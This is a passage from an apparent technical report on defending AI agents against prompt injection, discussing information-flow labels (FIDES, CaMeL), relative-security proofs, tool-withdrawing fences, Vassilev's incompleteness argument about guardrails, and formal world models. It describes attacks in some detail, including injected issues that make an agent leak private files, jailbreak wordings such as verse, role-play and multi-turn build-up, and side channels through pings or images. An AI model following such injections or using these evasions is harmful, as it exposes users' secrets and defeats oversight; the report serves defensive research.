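Across the four settings, checks cut the ordinary agent's average completion rate from about 84% to 42%, and FIDES raised it to 50%. Travel is the exception. Its tools could mostly run on untrusted data without breaking the rules, so the checks did not lower the ordinary agent's completion rate, while GPT-4o struggled with the extra mechanisms in FIDES. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

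FIDES slows the spread of labels by hiding data from the AI model. When a tool returns data with a more restrictive label than the context has, the system stores the data under a name and shows the AI model only the name. The AI model can still use that name to pass the data to another tool. For example, the documentation agent could copy a stranger's bug report into a private summary without its planner reading the report.

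When the planner needs to know something about the hidden text, it can ask a quarantined AI model a question with a restricted set of answers, such as the yes-or-no question "Does this issue report an error on the installation page?" The system includes the answer's type in its label. A policy can then accept a yes or no from an untrusted source, because it carries only one bit of information, while refusing free text from the same source. This controlled exception lets the stranger influence the plan, but only by choosing between two values.

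The safety of restricted answers depends on how many questions the agent asks. An agent that asks one yes-or-no question about each of a thousand issues lets strangers set a thousand bits. If it is choosing among 50 pages, those bits are enough for them to pick the page. Whoever writes the policy has to decide how much influence is acceptable. The AgentDojo experiments tested a version without restricted answers, so their results don't inform that decision.

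Without checks, 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With checks, the researchers counted no successful attacks against any of the designs after reviewing the benchmark's verdicts by hand. However, these results are not fully independent of the benchmark, because the researchers labelled a type of data as untrusted whenever at least one AgentDojo attack used it, whereas a real developer has to label data without knowing the attacks in advance.

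The review also excluded attacks that altered text without changing the agent's actions or revealing anything confidential. This is fair because FIDES's guarantees do not cover them. But a false installation instruction on a documentation page is one such attack, and it may be the harm the developer is most likely to face.

The guarantee also does not cover leaks through the agent's choice of action. Costa and colleagues prove a property called explicit secrecy, which covers only direct copying of secrets. If the agent reads a password and then publishes one of two harmless pages depending on the password's first letter, an observer learns something about the password even though neither page contains any part of it. A stricter rule would in effect forbid the agent from using any publicly visible tool once it had used one that may read something private.

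The documentation agent works largely through the command line, where a single command may read dozens of files. *Flowsh* extends labels to this setting. It tracks which files and network sources a command reads, holds back file changes until they pass the policy, and checks network requests before forwarding them. It also keeps the labels on files between sessions, because otherwise an agent could save a secret to a file in one session and read it back in the next without its label. It asks the user to approve any command that would break the policy.

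### An agent compared with its obedient twin

Useful agents disclose some private information on purpose, so requiring that nothing private ever gets out would rule out much of what people want from them. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that answers meeting requests using its user's calendar. Even when nobody attacks it, this assistant fails the classical standard of noninterference, which requires that nothing an outsider receives depends on private data.

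Dongol's framework, PlanTERS, compares the agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan under the same monitor, but whose AI model never follows instructions in untrusted text. The real agent is relatively secure if an injection lets an attacker distinguish only secrets that the attacker could also distinguish by sending some input to the reference agent. An email that says "send your calendar" causes no leak by this definition, because a genuine meeting request would also have obtained the calendar. An email that says "also include the reset code" does cause a leak, because the plan never sends that code to anyone.

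The central theorem concerns a "fence", a monitor that withdraws tools when the agent first reads untrusted content. If the fence covers every tool that an injection could call, and the agent never gets those tools back, the agent is relatively secure regardless of its plan or which text its AI model mistakes for an instruction. The theorem assumes that each injection triggers a single call, and that when the AI model follows an injection does not depend on the secrets or the monitor's responses. It also assumes that the attacker sees the content and order of the agent's messages but not their timing.

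An agent has to give up network access before it first reads untrusted content. Suppose the documentation agent reads an issue containing an injected instruction, then reads a private file, and only then gives up network access. The instruction can cause the agent to send out the file before it loses access. If the agent gives up access between reading the issue and the file, the file is safe, but the instruction may already have caused it to send out something it remembered from an earlier session. Giving up access before opening the issue prevents both leaks.

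Dongol analyzed the security of 25 small example agents, and a computer checked every step of the proofs. Ten are secure, nine leak, and for six the verdict depends on what the attacker can see or on other assumptions. The examples are test cases chosen to isolate particular mechanisms, and several of the "secure" verdicts cover only one attack, so the contrasts between similar agents are more useful than the totals, which do not estimate how many real agents are secure.

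| What the agent does | Protection | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Summarises an email and can also fetch web pages | None | Leaks |
| The same | Loses web access when it reads the email | Secure |
| The same | Marks the email as untrusted and asks the AI model not to obey it | Leaks, unless the AI model complies |
| Sends replies that the user approves | The user approves the next message, whatever it contains | Leaks |
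| The same | The user approves the exact message | Secure, unless the attacker can observe timing |
| Sends "1" or "0" depending on a quarantined AI model's answer | Labels on data, as in CaMeL's normal mode | Leaks |

The last row shows the same kind of leak as publishing one of two harmless pages. CaMeL has a strict mode that is meant to close this gap by also labelling values according to the conditions that led to them, but Dongol has not yet analysed this mode.

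Relative security can hold even when an attack makes a system reveal more than it normally would. Suppose an agent tells an outsider only whether a guessed password is right, and an injection makes it send the whole password. The agent still counts as relatively secure, because for any two passwords, some guess would have told them apart without the injection. Dongol defines a stricter version that excludes this case, and the fence theorem's guarantee satisfies it.

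Adding a restriction can also turn a secure agent into an insecure one. If a plan sends a secret to an outsider by design, an injection that sends the same secret by another route reveals nothing more. If the monitor then blocks the planned route, the reference no longer sends the secret, so the injection counts as a leak. The real agent can do no more than before, which is consistent with the earlier claim that restrictions only remove actions, but a developer who adds a restriction has to determine again whether the agent is secure.

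A monitor that refuses everything is easy to prove secure, because the reference can also do nothing. Usefulness therefore has to be measured separately. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) adopts this separation from cryptography, which defines what a system must do when nobody interferes separately from what an attacker with stated abilities must not achieve.

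PlanTERS covers only leaks, so it excludes an injection that deletes the project's history without revealing anything, although a fence covering the tool involved would block the deletion. It also excludes teams of agents, poisoned tool descriptions, mistakes by the planner, and tools such as search engines whose replies depend on what the agent sends them. The most important exclusion in practice is agents whose AI model chooses every call, as in the familiar agent loop where the model looks at each result and decides what to do next. These agents have no plan fixed before the first untrusted read, so there is no reference agent to compare them with.

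### What the proofs take for granted

Dongol lists seven assumptions about the software that runs the agent:

- A trusted interpreter carries out the plan, and the AI model cannot skip or change its steps.
- The AI model reaches tools and untrusted sources only through the monitor.
- Untrusted content enters the AI model's context only after the monitor has allowed the read.
- When the monitor refuses a request, the attacker sees no effect.
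- The attacker cannot observe the monitor's state or the agent's internal steps.
- A new session removes everything the AI model retained from untrusted content.
- The attacker cannot write to any source that the plan treats as trusted.

These assumptions all sound reasonable, but they are easy to break by accident. If the agent's reply to the user loads an image from the attacker's server, the attacker can observe an internal step. A calendar that accepts invitations from outsiders is not a trusted source. Claude Code's designers let `ping` run without approval, and a monitor with the same oversight would break the second assumption. In each case the theorem would still be true, but it would no longer apply to the agent in use.

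The enforcing software can also differ from the design that people reason about. Peters-Gill and colleagues discuss two flaws that Garby and colleagues found in CaMeL. First, its interpreter misses some dependencies that arise from conditions. For example, suppose a program sets a value to 0 and changes it to 1 only if an issue contains a certain word. If the value stays 0, the interpreter may still label it as trusted, even though it reveals that the word is absent. Second, CaMeL retries after a failure, and repeated retries can leak information when failures depend on the policy. Multi-CaMeL does not retry, but it inherits the first flaw.

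The seL4 kernel shows that an assumption can fail even when the proof and the software are sound. Its confidentiality proof is machine-checked, but Spectre matters even if that proof contains no mistakes. When a processor executes instructions early based on a wrong guess, it discards the results but leaves traces in its cache, a small, fast memory. Spectre relies on these traces, which another program can detect by timing its own access to memory. The related flaw Meltdown let ordinary programs read the kernel's memory on affected processors.

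The seL4 proof relied on a description of the hardware that left out such traces, so it did not cover what they might reveal. In this report's terms, the system model was incomplete at a level that software engineers normally take as given. More careful work on the proof would not have exposed the gap, because the proof started from that description.

The discovery did lead to better theory. Dongol and others first developed relative security for these processor flaws, comparing a processor that runs ahead with one that executes each instruction in order. PlanTERS applies that comparison to agents. It too leaves out side channels, except for the timing of the agent's steps, so anyone relying on its theorems has to consider the other channels separately.

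In an agent, the fence has to go at the first untrusted read, which is earlier than in a processor. A program running on a processor already contains the instruction that leaks, so engineers can place the fence just before that instruction. In an agent, the leaking action comes from the injected text, and the AI model may take that action at any time after reading the text.

### Guarantees kept and tasks lost

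If these assumptions hold, a developer can guarantee three things about the documentation agent without predicting how its AI model will behave. A fixed plan prevents issues from adding actions. Labels prevent the agent from copying private data to a public page. A fence prevents the agent from using the tools it has given up, even if its AI model follows every instruction it reads.

These guarantees cover only actions and data flows. They don't ensure that a correction is accurate, that the quarantined AI model interprets an issue correctly, or that the planner's plan matches what the developer meant. The developer can limit the consequences of such errors by allowing the agent to write only drafts, but someone still has to read the drafts.

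Enforcement interferes most with tasks in which the agent must learn what to do from what it reads. Costa and colleagues call a task data-dependent if no single sequence of actions solves it for all possible data. They classify 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks and 10% of its travel tasks this way, but about 43% of those in banking and Slack. Some banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. FIDES blocks many of these, which the researchers consider correct because the monitor cannot distinguish such a request from an injection.

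A fixed plan can handle some data-dependent tasks if the planner foresees the possibilities and writes a branch for each. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks need a new plan or policy partway through. The paper considers this a weakness of the benchmark because it makes fixed plans look more useful than they would be in a changing environment. If that is right, the losses measured on AgentDojo understate the losses in open-ended work.

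Software development is that kind of work. Xiang and colleagues point out that nobody knows in advance which files an agent will need to read, change or run while debugging. A missing package or an outdated interface can make a fixed plan fail even without an attack. The documentation agent would have the same problem if someone filed an issue saying that an example no longer worked. To correct the page, it might have to run the example, read the error, look up a replacement for an old command and try again, with each step depending on the result of the one before.

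The developer could let the agent revise its plan after reading the error. But a stranger who can influence the error message could then influence the plan, so there would no longer be a guarantee that outside text can't add an action. Xiang and colleagues accept this risk in exchange for a useful general-purpose agent. They would let the plan and the policy change during the task and concentrate on distinguishing legitimate changes from malicious ones, which would sometimes require the judgement of another AI model or a person.

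## The case that no fixed design is enough and defence must be continuous

If an agent may revise its plan as it reads, part of its security depends on telling legitimate text from malicious text. Vassilev argues in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (*IEEE Security & Privacy*, May–June 2026) that no finite set of guardrails can do this against people who keep looking for a way past them. In announcing the paper, NIST urged organisations to move away from a "one and done" model, in which developers secure a system before release and then treat the job as finished.

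### Finite guardrails and open-ended language

Companies build guardrails to make their chatbots refuse some requests, such as one for bomb-making instructions. These guardrails look for keywords, intentions or known harmful patterns. Vassilev lists ways around them. An attacker can put the request in verse or a rare dialect, wrap it in a professional role-play, build up to it over several turns, or draw the forbidden word with keyboard characters and explain how to read the drawing. Some sentences are ambiguous without any trick. "Show me how people break encryption systems used by banks" could come from a historian, a cryptography student or a thief, and the surrounding text may not show which. Retrieved documents can cause the same problems for a guardrail, and the documentation agent retrieves one every time it opens an issue.

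Vassilev expects attackers to find gaps in a company's rules, however carefully they are written, because a finite set of rules can't cover the unlimited ways to rephrase a prompt. He recommends three continuous activities. Red teams, who attack a system on its owner's behalf, look for hostile prompts before real attackers find them. Developers update the guardrails to cover what the red teams find. Operators limit the damage an attack can do and prepare to recover quickly, because they should expect some attack to succeed. The aim is to make finding new exploits require more resources than attackers have.

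There is a case for continuous defence even if guardrails rarely fail. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) gives repeated exposure as a reason rare failures still matter. If one hostile prompt in 10,000 gets through and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds in 10,000 attempts is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%.

### The proof

Vassilev also offers a mathematical proof, adapted from Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931. Gödel showed that any consistent set of rules that a program can list, and that is strong enough for arithmetic, leaves some true statements unprovable. Vassilev uses Gregory Chaitin's 1974 version, which concerns the length of computer programs. A text's Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A very short program can print "ab" a million times, but a program that prints a million random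 letters more or less has to contain them.

The proof goes as follows.

1. A checker receives a statement and a proposed proof. It accepts only if the statement is true and the proof is one it can verify. Vassilev treats guardrails of every kind as checkers, including prompt filters, approval procedures and access controls.
2. The set of forbidden prompts is infinite. If it were finite, it would have a longest member. An attacker could put a harmless question about the weather in front of that prompt, followed by "Ignore this". The result would be a longer prompt that the policy also forbids, which is a contradiction.
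3. For a forbidden prompt *x* and a number *n*, consider the statement "every program that outputs *x* is longer than *n* bits".
4. There are fewer than 2^(*n*+1) programs of at most *n* bits, and each outputs at most one prompt. Since there are infinitely many forbidden prompts, the statement is true for infinitely many of them.
5. Now write a search program. It goes through the forbidden prompts and all possible proofs, shortest first. If the checker ever accepts a proof of the statement for some *x*, the program outputs that *x* and stops.
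6. The search program is short. Only the number *n* varies from one version to the next, and writing *n* takes about log₂ *n* bits. The total is therefore about *c* + log₂ *n*, where the constant *c* covers everything else, including the checker. If *c* is 10,000 bits and *n* is 20,000, the program has about 10,015 bits, well under *n*.
7. Suppose the search program stops and outputs *x*. Then a program shorter than *n* bits outputs *x*, although the checker has just accepted a proof that no such program exists. The checker accepts only true statements, so the search program can never stop. But it would have stopped if the checker accepted a proof of any of the true statements in step 4. Those statements are therefore true, and the checker accepts no proof of them.

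This argument is sound if the search program can list the forbidden prompts. It shows that a fixed checker cannot prove certain true statements about forbidden prompts.

### What the unprovable statement is about

Vassilev's conclusion that some prompts will evade any policy doesn't follow from the proof, though Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* repeated the conclusion. The unprovable statement is that no short program outputs a given prompt, and a filter can block or allow the prompt without a proof of that.

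A prompt might ask for the developer's cloud credentials in plain words and then add a million random letters. Almost certainly no short program outputs this prompt, but a checker much smaller than the prompt cannot prove that none does. A filter that looks for the word "credentials" still blocks it.

A further difficulty is that the proof covers only prompts that the policy already stops, because Vassilev defines the forbidden prompts as those that the policy deems unacceptable "and blocks". The search program in step 5 also has to distinguish these prompts from all others. If it can do so in finite time, a developer could use the same procedure as a filter that makes no mistakes about the policy as written. The proof leaves out the prompts that worry Vassilev in his discussion of language, which violate what the company wanted but are not recognised by its rules.

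A filter that blocks every prompt is useless, but it is a counterexample to the claim that some prompt always gets through. The theorem still applies because the filter forbids infinitely many prompts, and some of them have a complexity that no fixed checker can prove.

The other is a documentation agent with no network access. Even if a prompt gets past the filter, it can't make the agent use a connection the agent doesn't have. The credentials might still leak through a flaw in the software that confines the agent or through a public page the agent is allowed to edit, but a theorem about program length doesn't apply to either.

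Part of the trouble is that "guardrail" refers to different things. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) separates intrinsic guardrails, which shape what an AI model is disposed to do, from external ones, which limit what an agent can do. The worry about persuasive wording applies to intrinsic guardrails and to filters that interpret text. Whether attackers actually get past those is an empirical question, and the record of successful attacks supports Vassilev's pessimism much better than his theorem does.

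### Finite context windows

Real AI models accept only a limited amount of text at once, called the context window. Vassilev therefore gives a second version of the theorem for a finite set of prompts, but the mathematics of this version itself has problems.

Vassilev's proof considers two cases. Either short programs output all the forbidden prompts, or at least one forbidden prompt has no short program. In the first case, the statement "no short program outputs this prompt" is false for every forbidden prompt, so the checker is right to reject it. Vassilev counts this case as satisfying the theorem, but the theorem requires a true statement that the checker cannot prove, and this case does not supply one.

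Vassilev runs the search program again for the remaining case. The contradiction arises only if *n* is larger than the length of the search program. A finite window limits *n*, because any prompt can be printed by a program only slightly longer than the prompt itself. The argument therefore works only if the search program, including the checker inside it, is shorter than the longest prompts.

Suppose the window holds a million tokens, the word fragments in which AI models process text. Vassilev puts the average token at four characters, so at eight bits per character the longest prompt has 32 million bits. A hand-written set of rules is much smaller than that, so the argument can work. But a guardrail that is itself an AI model with a billion parameters takes up at least a billion bits. A search program containing it would be longer than any prompt, and no contradiction would follow.

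Vassilev's simpler point, that nobody can test every prompt, still holds. If an AI model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a context window of a million tokens can hold 10^5,000,000 different prompts. This does not rule out proof, because a proof can cover inputs that nobody tests, just as engineers can prove that a program adds correctly without testing every pair of numbers.

### When a perfect guard can exist

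*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) comes closer to supporting the popular version of Vassilev's theorem. It shows that, for an AI model that could produce any finite text, a guard can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that a program can always determine in finite time whether a text is forbidden. If the policy is undecidable, every guard misjudges infinitely many texts, so a guard that lets nothing forbidden through must block infinitely many permitted texts.

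Whether a perfect guard is possible depends on the policy. A ban on certain phrases is decidable, but a ban on programs that would ever delete a file is not, because enforcing it requires predicting what any program will do. The result also assumes outputs of unlimited length. For an AI model that stops at a fixed length, a perfect guard exists in principle, though this does not show how to build it or what resources it would need.

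Controlling actions is easier than judging text. A monitor can enforce a ban on certain actions exactly if somebody has listed the actions and the monitor detects each one in time to stop it. It does not have to predict whether a program will delete the project's history, because it can block the deletion when the program attempts it. But if the agent writes a false installation instruction, the harm lies in the text, and the monitor would have to predict what the text will lead readers to do. This is a theoretical reason why CaMeL and FIDES do not guarantee that a correction is true.

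A guard can make infinitely many errors and still err rarely. Amer and colleagues show that for any fixed pattern of use, some guard lets nothing forbidden through and blocks permitted outputs as rarely as desired. Such a guard could correctly classify a finite set of outputs that covers almost all use and block everything else. If the policy is undecidable, no single procedure can construct these guards for every such set, but the result still means that impossibility theorems of this kind set no minimum error rate.

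Attackers change this picture because they choose unusual inputs on purpose. Amer and colleagues give a lower limit for the expected loss per use:

expected loss ≥ α × σ × λ

Here α is the share of uses that are hostile, σ is the chance that a hostile user obtains a forbidden output, and λ is the least damage such an output does. As an invented example, if one use in 1,000 is hostile, half of those succeed and each success costs at least $10,000, the expected loss is at least $5 per use. The guard's accuracy for ordinary users does not affect this bound. This is a good argument for looking for attacks continually, and it does not depend on a theorem about incompleteness.

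Amer and colleagues also argue that blocking more is not always the cautious choice. If the developer blocks all reports from strangers, the developer may miss a warning that an installation command on the project's own page erases files.

### Limits on judging every program

Two other papers from 2026 argue for broader limits on verification. Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, credits Vassilev as a key inspiration and uses the same search argument. He describes each case as a combination of an input, an AI system's output and a policy. His theorem is that for any fixed set of rules there is a threshold *n* such that the rules can never prove that a case both complies with the policy and has a complexity greater than *n*. He concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant cases of high complexity.

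That conclusion is too broad, for much the same reason as Vassilev's. The theorem concerns a joint statement, and only the half about complexity cannot be proved. Suppose the policy requires a car to keep a minimum stopping distance. The car's sensor record may be very complex, but if it includes the distance, checking the rule takes one comparison. A verifier can therefore approve the case without knowing its complexity.

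Hasan recommends that each output come with its own proof of compliance. This can be useful because checking a proof is usually easier than finding one. But it does not remove the limit set by an incompleteness theorem, because the AI system cannot attach a proof where the rules provide none.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) starts from Rice's theorem of 1953, which states that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. Real computers are finite, so a verifier could in principle check one fixed system by exhaustive search, but no verifier can certify safety across all possible finite systems. Gumbau Mezquita bases this limit on a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot published in 1950, which states that no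 algorithm can decide, for every logical statement, whether it holds in all finite structures. Even for one system, exhaustive search may be impossible in practice, just as nobody can examine every position in chess, although the game is finite.

He then applies Rice's theorem to systems that modify themselves. For a broad class of possible modifications, no algorithm can decide in general whether a system that is safe now will still be safe after its next modification. He argues that supervision by another AI system does not help, because a supervisor capable enough for the job would be equally hard to verify. He concludes that a system cannot be both fully general and permanently certified as safe.

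These theorems rule out a universal method, but a developer has one system to secure and can decide how to build it. Hasan and Gumbau Mezquita draw their broader conclusions as if developers needed a universal method. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that his result no longer applies if designers restrict the changes a system may make, though the system then loses some capacity for self-improvement. He also writes that whether a deployed system actually fails is "an empirical question about that system's specific behaviour".

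### Building a program that people can verify

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives the example of an AI assistant that writes a program to search the even numbers from 4 upwards for one that is not the sum of two primes. If the program finds one, it performs a forbidden action, which Pérez-Acle calls opening the safe. Mathematicians have conjectured since the eighteenth century that no such number exists, but nobody has proved it, so nobody can certify that the program is safe.

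Pérez-Acle proves that no rulebook with checkable evidence can approve every safe program without also approving an unsafe one. For any rulebook that approves only safe programs, he constructs a safe program that it doesn't approve. The program searches for evidence that the rulebook approves it, and if it finds any, it opens the safe, which is forbidden. Approval would therefore make the program unsafe, so the rulebook can never approve it, and the program never opens the safe.

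A gatekeeper can refuse both programs, because it only has to approve the programs its users depend on and refuse every unsafe one. The eBPF verifier, for example, checks small programs before they run inside an operating system's kernel. It admits those it can prove safe and rejects the others, including some that would have been harmless. Developers therefore have to write their programs in a form the verifier can prove safe.

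The builders of the documentation agent's monitor have the same freedom. They can write it as a short program that compares each requested file with a list of permitted folders, has no learned component, and contains only loops that end. Engineers can then prove properties of that program, as researchers did for the seL4 kernel. Rice's theorem does not prevent this, because the engineers do not need a method that also works on the prime-number program. They also do not need to verify the AI model, because the monitor treats it as untrusted.

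Pérez-Acle also measured how often hard cases turn up by chance. Of 2.2 million random programs, excluding those he could not classify, 1.6% were unsafe. Running each program for only eight steps missed up to 30% of the unsafe ones, depending on program length, but running it for 128 steps missed none. However, every checker that did not run a program for its whole time limit was wrong about the program designed to defeat that checker.

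This supports Vassilev's concern about adaptive attackers, at least for components that judge what attackers write. It also matters for code that the agent writes under a stranger's influence. Pérez-Acle proves that a check which is always right about time-limited programs must, for some of them, take about as long as running them. In the worst case, the developer therefore gains little from inspecting the code beforehand, and may as well run it in confinement, using a monitor that the attacker did not write to stop it if it attempts something forbidden.

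### Whether defenders can stay ahead

Vassilev's recommendations could be right even though his theorem does not establish them. Whether they are right depends on how attackers and defenders fare in practice, and he is cautious about this. He writes that adding newly discovered hostile prompts to the policy "may be effective", but offers no measurements.

Red-teaming helps far more when a few flaws account for most attacks than when attacks are spread evenly across many. If 10,000 kinds of wording defeat a guardrail, all equally easy to find, and a red team finds and fixes 1,000 of them, an attacker who then tries one of the 10,000 at random still succeeds nine times out of ten. If a few dozen kinds account for most of what people find, the same work stops most attacks. A developer can learn something about which case applies by tracking how long the team takes to find each new flaw. It is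 encouraging if that time increases, but the figure depends on the team's methods, and an attacker may use others.

Blocking prompts one at a time can never stop every attack, as step 2 of Vassilev's proof shows. If a rule blocks only one exact prompt, an attacker can add an unrelated sentence and try again. An update is of little use unless it covers a whole class of attacks, and a developer cannot easily tell how large a class it covers. Flaws outside the AI model are often easier to fix permanently, as four possible reports about the documentation agent show.

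| What someone reports | Who can fix it | How long the fix should last |
|---|---|---|
| The agent may run `ping` without approval | The agent's maker | Until new commands or options open another route |
| The agent's account can read the cloud credentials | The developer | Until somebody widens the permissions |
| A certain wording makes the AI model treat an issue as an instruction | The AI model's vendor | Until an attacker finds another wording |
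| A stranger's false correction reached a published page | The maintainer who reviews pages | For that page only |

Each update also changes the system, so earlier evidence about it may no longer hold.

The attack-cost argument does not require patching to converge. It requires only that attacks stop being worthwhile. Vassilev notes that once attackers find a weakness in one company's system, they soon exploit it in others that share it. An attack is therefore profitable if

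number of victims × gain per victim > cost of finding the exploit

Suppose an exploit costs $50,000 to find and brings in $100 from each of 1,000 victims, for a profit of $50,000. Red-teaming and updates can raise the cost of finding it, but reducing the attacker's revenue matters just as much. If operators apply a fix before the attack reaches its 500th victim, the attacker loses money. The attacker also loses money if tighter permissions reduce the gain to $20 per victim, and this works even if no defender has found the flaw. Limiting damage, the last of Vassilev's three activities, therefore relies heavily on the fixed engineering that he seems to treat as less important.

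The inequality applies to attackers who want money. A government that wants one particular secret may spend far more than the secret would sell for, which is presumably why Vassilev sets the harder goal of exceeding attackers' resources. He doesn't explain how to estimate those resources or how to tell when a defender has exceeded them.

Quick fixes also depend on reports reaching someone who can act on them. Conventional security has CVE, a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities that began in 1999. Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, argue that merely adapting such arrangements to AI is "doomed to fail". Someone who finds a flaw in publicly available software can share the code so that others can confirm the problem. But vendors often keep their AI models and data secret, so outsiders may be unable to reproduce a flaw. An attack on one AI model also tends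 to work on many others, which leaves it unclear who should fix it. If a certain wording in an issue defeats AI models from four vendors, the finder must tell four companies, and each can treat it as a problem for the whole field.

General schemes for reporting AI incidents do not fill the gap. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development has a common format with 29 fields, including who suffered harm, but none describes the attacker or the weakness. In a revision of their paper, Bieringer and colleagues compared nine collections of AI incidents as of June 2025. Only three took direct submissions, and only one was devoted to AI security. This evidence covers how the schemes work, but not how many reports fail to reach a developer or how long the others take.

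Bieringer and colleagues propose an independent body to oversee the reporting of AI security incidents and guide the organisations involved. It would have to decide how widely to share each report. Vendors of similar AI models need the details to protect their own, but attackers can use the same details to identify systems that are still vulnerable.

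## The case for building the missing system model

Red teams and incident reports reveal the gaps in a system model one at a time, often after somebody has exploited them. Researchers in formal methods, a branch of computer science, would rather fill those gaps in advance. If no adequate description of an AI system and its surroundings exists, they want to build one and use it to prove mathematically that the system meets its requirements.

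*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017; first circulated in 2016) explains why this is hard. A verification tool needs a description of the system, a description of its environment and a property the system should have. It outputs yes, sometimes with a proof, or no, usually with an example of how the property fails.

Engineers who verify a device driver know exactly where it interacts with the rest of the computer. They can model the rest as doing anything that a few constraints permit, including things that would never happen. This over-approximation is safe because a proof that holds for all the permitted behavior also holds for the real behavior. For a car in rush-hour traffic, however, engineers may be unable even to list the variables that matter. If they let other drivers do anything at all, the verification tool reports so many impossible crashes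 that its results are useless. Verification also needs a specification and a model of the system, which are no easier to write. Nobody has a precise definition of a pedestrian to check an image classifier against, and the classifier may change as it learns.

Seshia and colleagues suggest specifying the whole system instead of the learned part. For a car, "keep a minimum distance from every object" is a precise specification that does not mention the classifier. They also recommend looking for assumptions about the environment that are sufficient to prove the car meets the specification and that the car can check as it drives. If an assumption fails, the car can at least detect that the proof no longer applies. When they wrote, researchers had extracted such assumptions only in simple cases.

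### World model, specification and verifier

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) turned these ideas into a general programme for AI safety. A "guaranteed safe" system has a quantitative guarantee that rests on three components. The world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, the safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and the verifier shows that, if the world model is right, the system meets the specification. The guarantee can be a proof that violations never happen or an upper limit on their probability.

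A world model lets a guarantee cover consequences as well as outputs. For example, to prove that an installation command written by the documentation agent is harmless, somebody has to describe the reader's computer and what the command would do to it.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade world models from 0 to 5. The right-hand column below applies their levels to the installation command.

| Level | What describes the world | Possible basis for judging the command |
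|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing explicit, only assumptions implicit in the training data and the implementation | The AI model's general experience of such commands |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can interpret | A network that predicts the command's effects |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested against models that people have made | A network that proposes explicit accounts of how installation works |
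| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | An account that the installer's maintainers have checked |
| 4 | Models formally verified as sound simplifications of physical laws | A description of the computer proved faithful down to its circuits |
| 5 | No world model, because the specification must hold in all possible worlds | A rule that the page may contain no commands |

The ranking reflects how much safety each level would provide if achieved, not how likely anyone is to achieve it. A single system can mix levels, with a strict description of its sensors and a looser one of the people around it.

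The other two components have similar scales. Specifications range from none to one that encodes everything people might want in every context. Verifiers range from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, which gives a proof short enough for people to read. Automated red-teaming is at levels 4 and 5. Dalrymple and colleagues think strong guarantees need at least level 8, where the verifier can calculate how much of the system's possible behaviour it has not yet covered.

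The world model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification, by over-approximation where feasible, but it does not have to describe everything else. It must therefore be complete in the sense that security engineers need. As in the rush-hour traffic example, a model loose enough to cover all these effects may be too loose to prove anything useful.

### An opponent who looks for what was left out

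Dalrymple and colleagues cite bridge building as an encouraging precedent. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a deeper theory of civil engineering later cut the failure rate to under 0.4% per decade. This is a good argument for modelling, but the analogy leaves out attackers, who can study an AI system to find conditions its designers overlooked.

The same problem affects their simple formula for errors in a world model. Suppose the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. A system that is provably safe over *n* steps in the world model then stays safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^*n*. If ε is 1 in 10,000 and *n* is 1,000, this lower bound is about 90%. If errors occur by chance, engineers might estimate ε from ordinary use. But an attacker looks for a situation that the world model gets wrong and causes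 it repeatedly. The formula still holds if ε accounts for such attacks, but engineers cannot estimate that ε from ordinary use.

A world model for security has to include an attacker and everything the attacker can observe, reach and try. Dalrymple and colleagues make the threat model part of the world model in their example of an AI system that translates programs between programming languages. Engineers can let the attacker in the model send any sequence of bytes. The proof then covers even sequences that nobody has thought of, so engineers do not have to predict the attacker's choices.

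This works only for channels that the world model contains. If the model treats `ping` as a command that sends no data, a proof about every possible file and message doesn't cover secrets hidden in a name lookup. Engineers can often leave a very unlikely path out of a physical safety analysis, but not out of a security analysis, because attackers will look for unlikely paths once the obvious ones are closed.

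*Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for cybersecurity proposals from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), includes an example of such a world model. It describes software that decides which devices on a private network may contact each other. The attacker can tamper with the software's traffic, try to enrol an unauthorised device, or take over a legitimate one and try to keep its access after an administrator revokes it. The proof would show that only authorised devices can find and reach each resource, assuming that the encrypted connections work and that whoever issues identities does so correctly. It would therefore not cover an attacker who gets in by persuading a help desk to issue them an identity.

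ARIA makes a bolder claim about "pure cyber", meaning attacks that consist of sending bits to code running on hardware. It argues that these attacks can take only a limited set of routes, which can in principle be fully described, so a proof covering all of them would leave no attacks of this kind to find. The definition excludes social engineering, misconfiguration, compromised suppliers and physical side channels. ARIA puts pure cyber at 30–40% of the total cost of cyberattacks, so even complete success would leave most of that cost in place.

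Prompt injection does not fit neatly on either side of this line. It arrives as bits, but it works much like social engineering.

### One in a million and one in a hundred

Suppose engineers prove that the chance of a violation in a given year is at most one in a million, provided the world model is right. They also think there is a 1% chance that the world model omits a path an attacker could use. In the worst case, an omission always leads to a violation, so

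overall chance of a violation ≤ 0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.01

The overall limit is about 1%, which is 10,000 times the proven figure. The table shows the effect of improving the proof or the world model.

| Limit proved if the world model is right | Chance of a relevant omission | Overall limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1% | 1.0001% |
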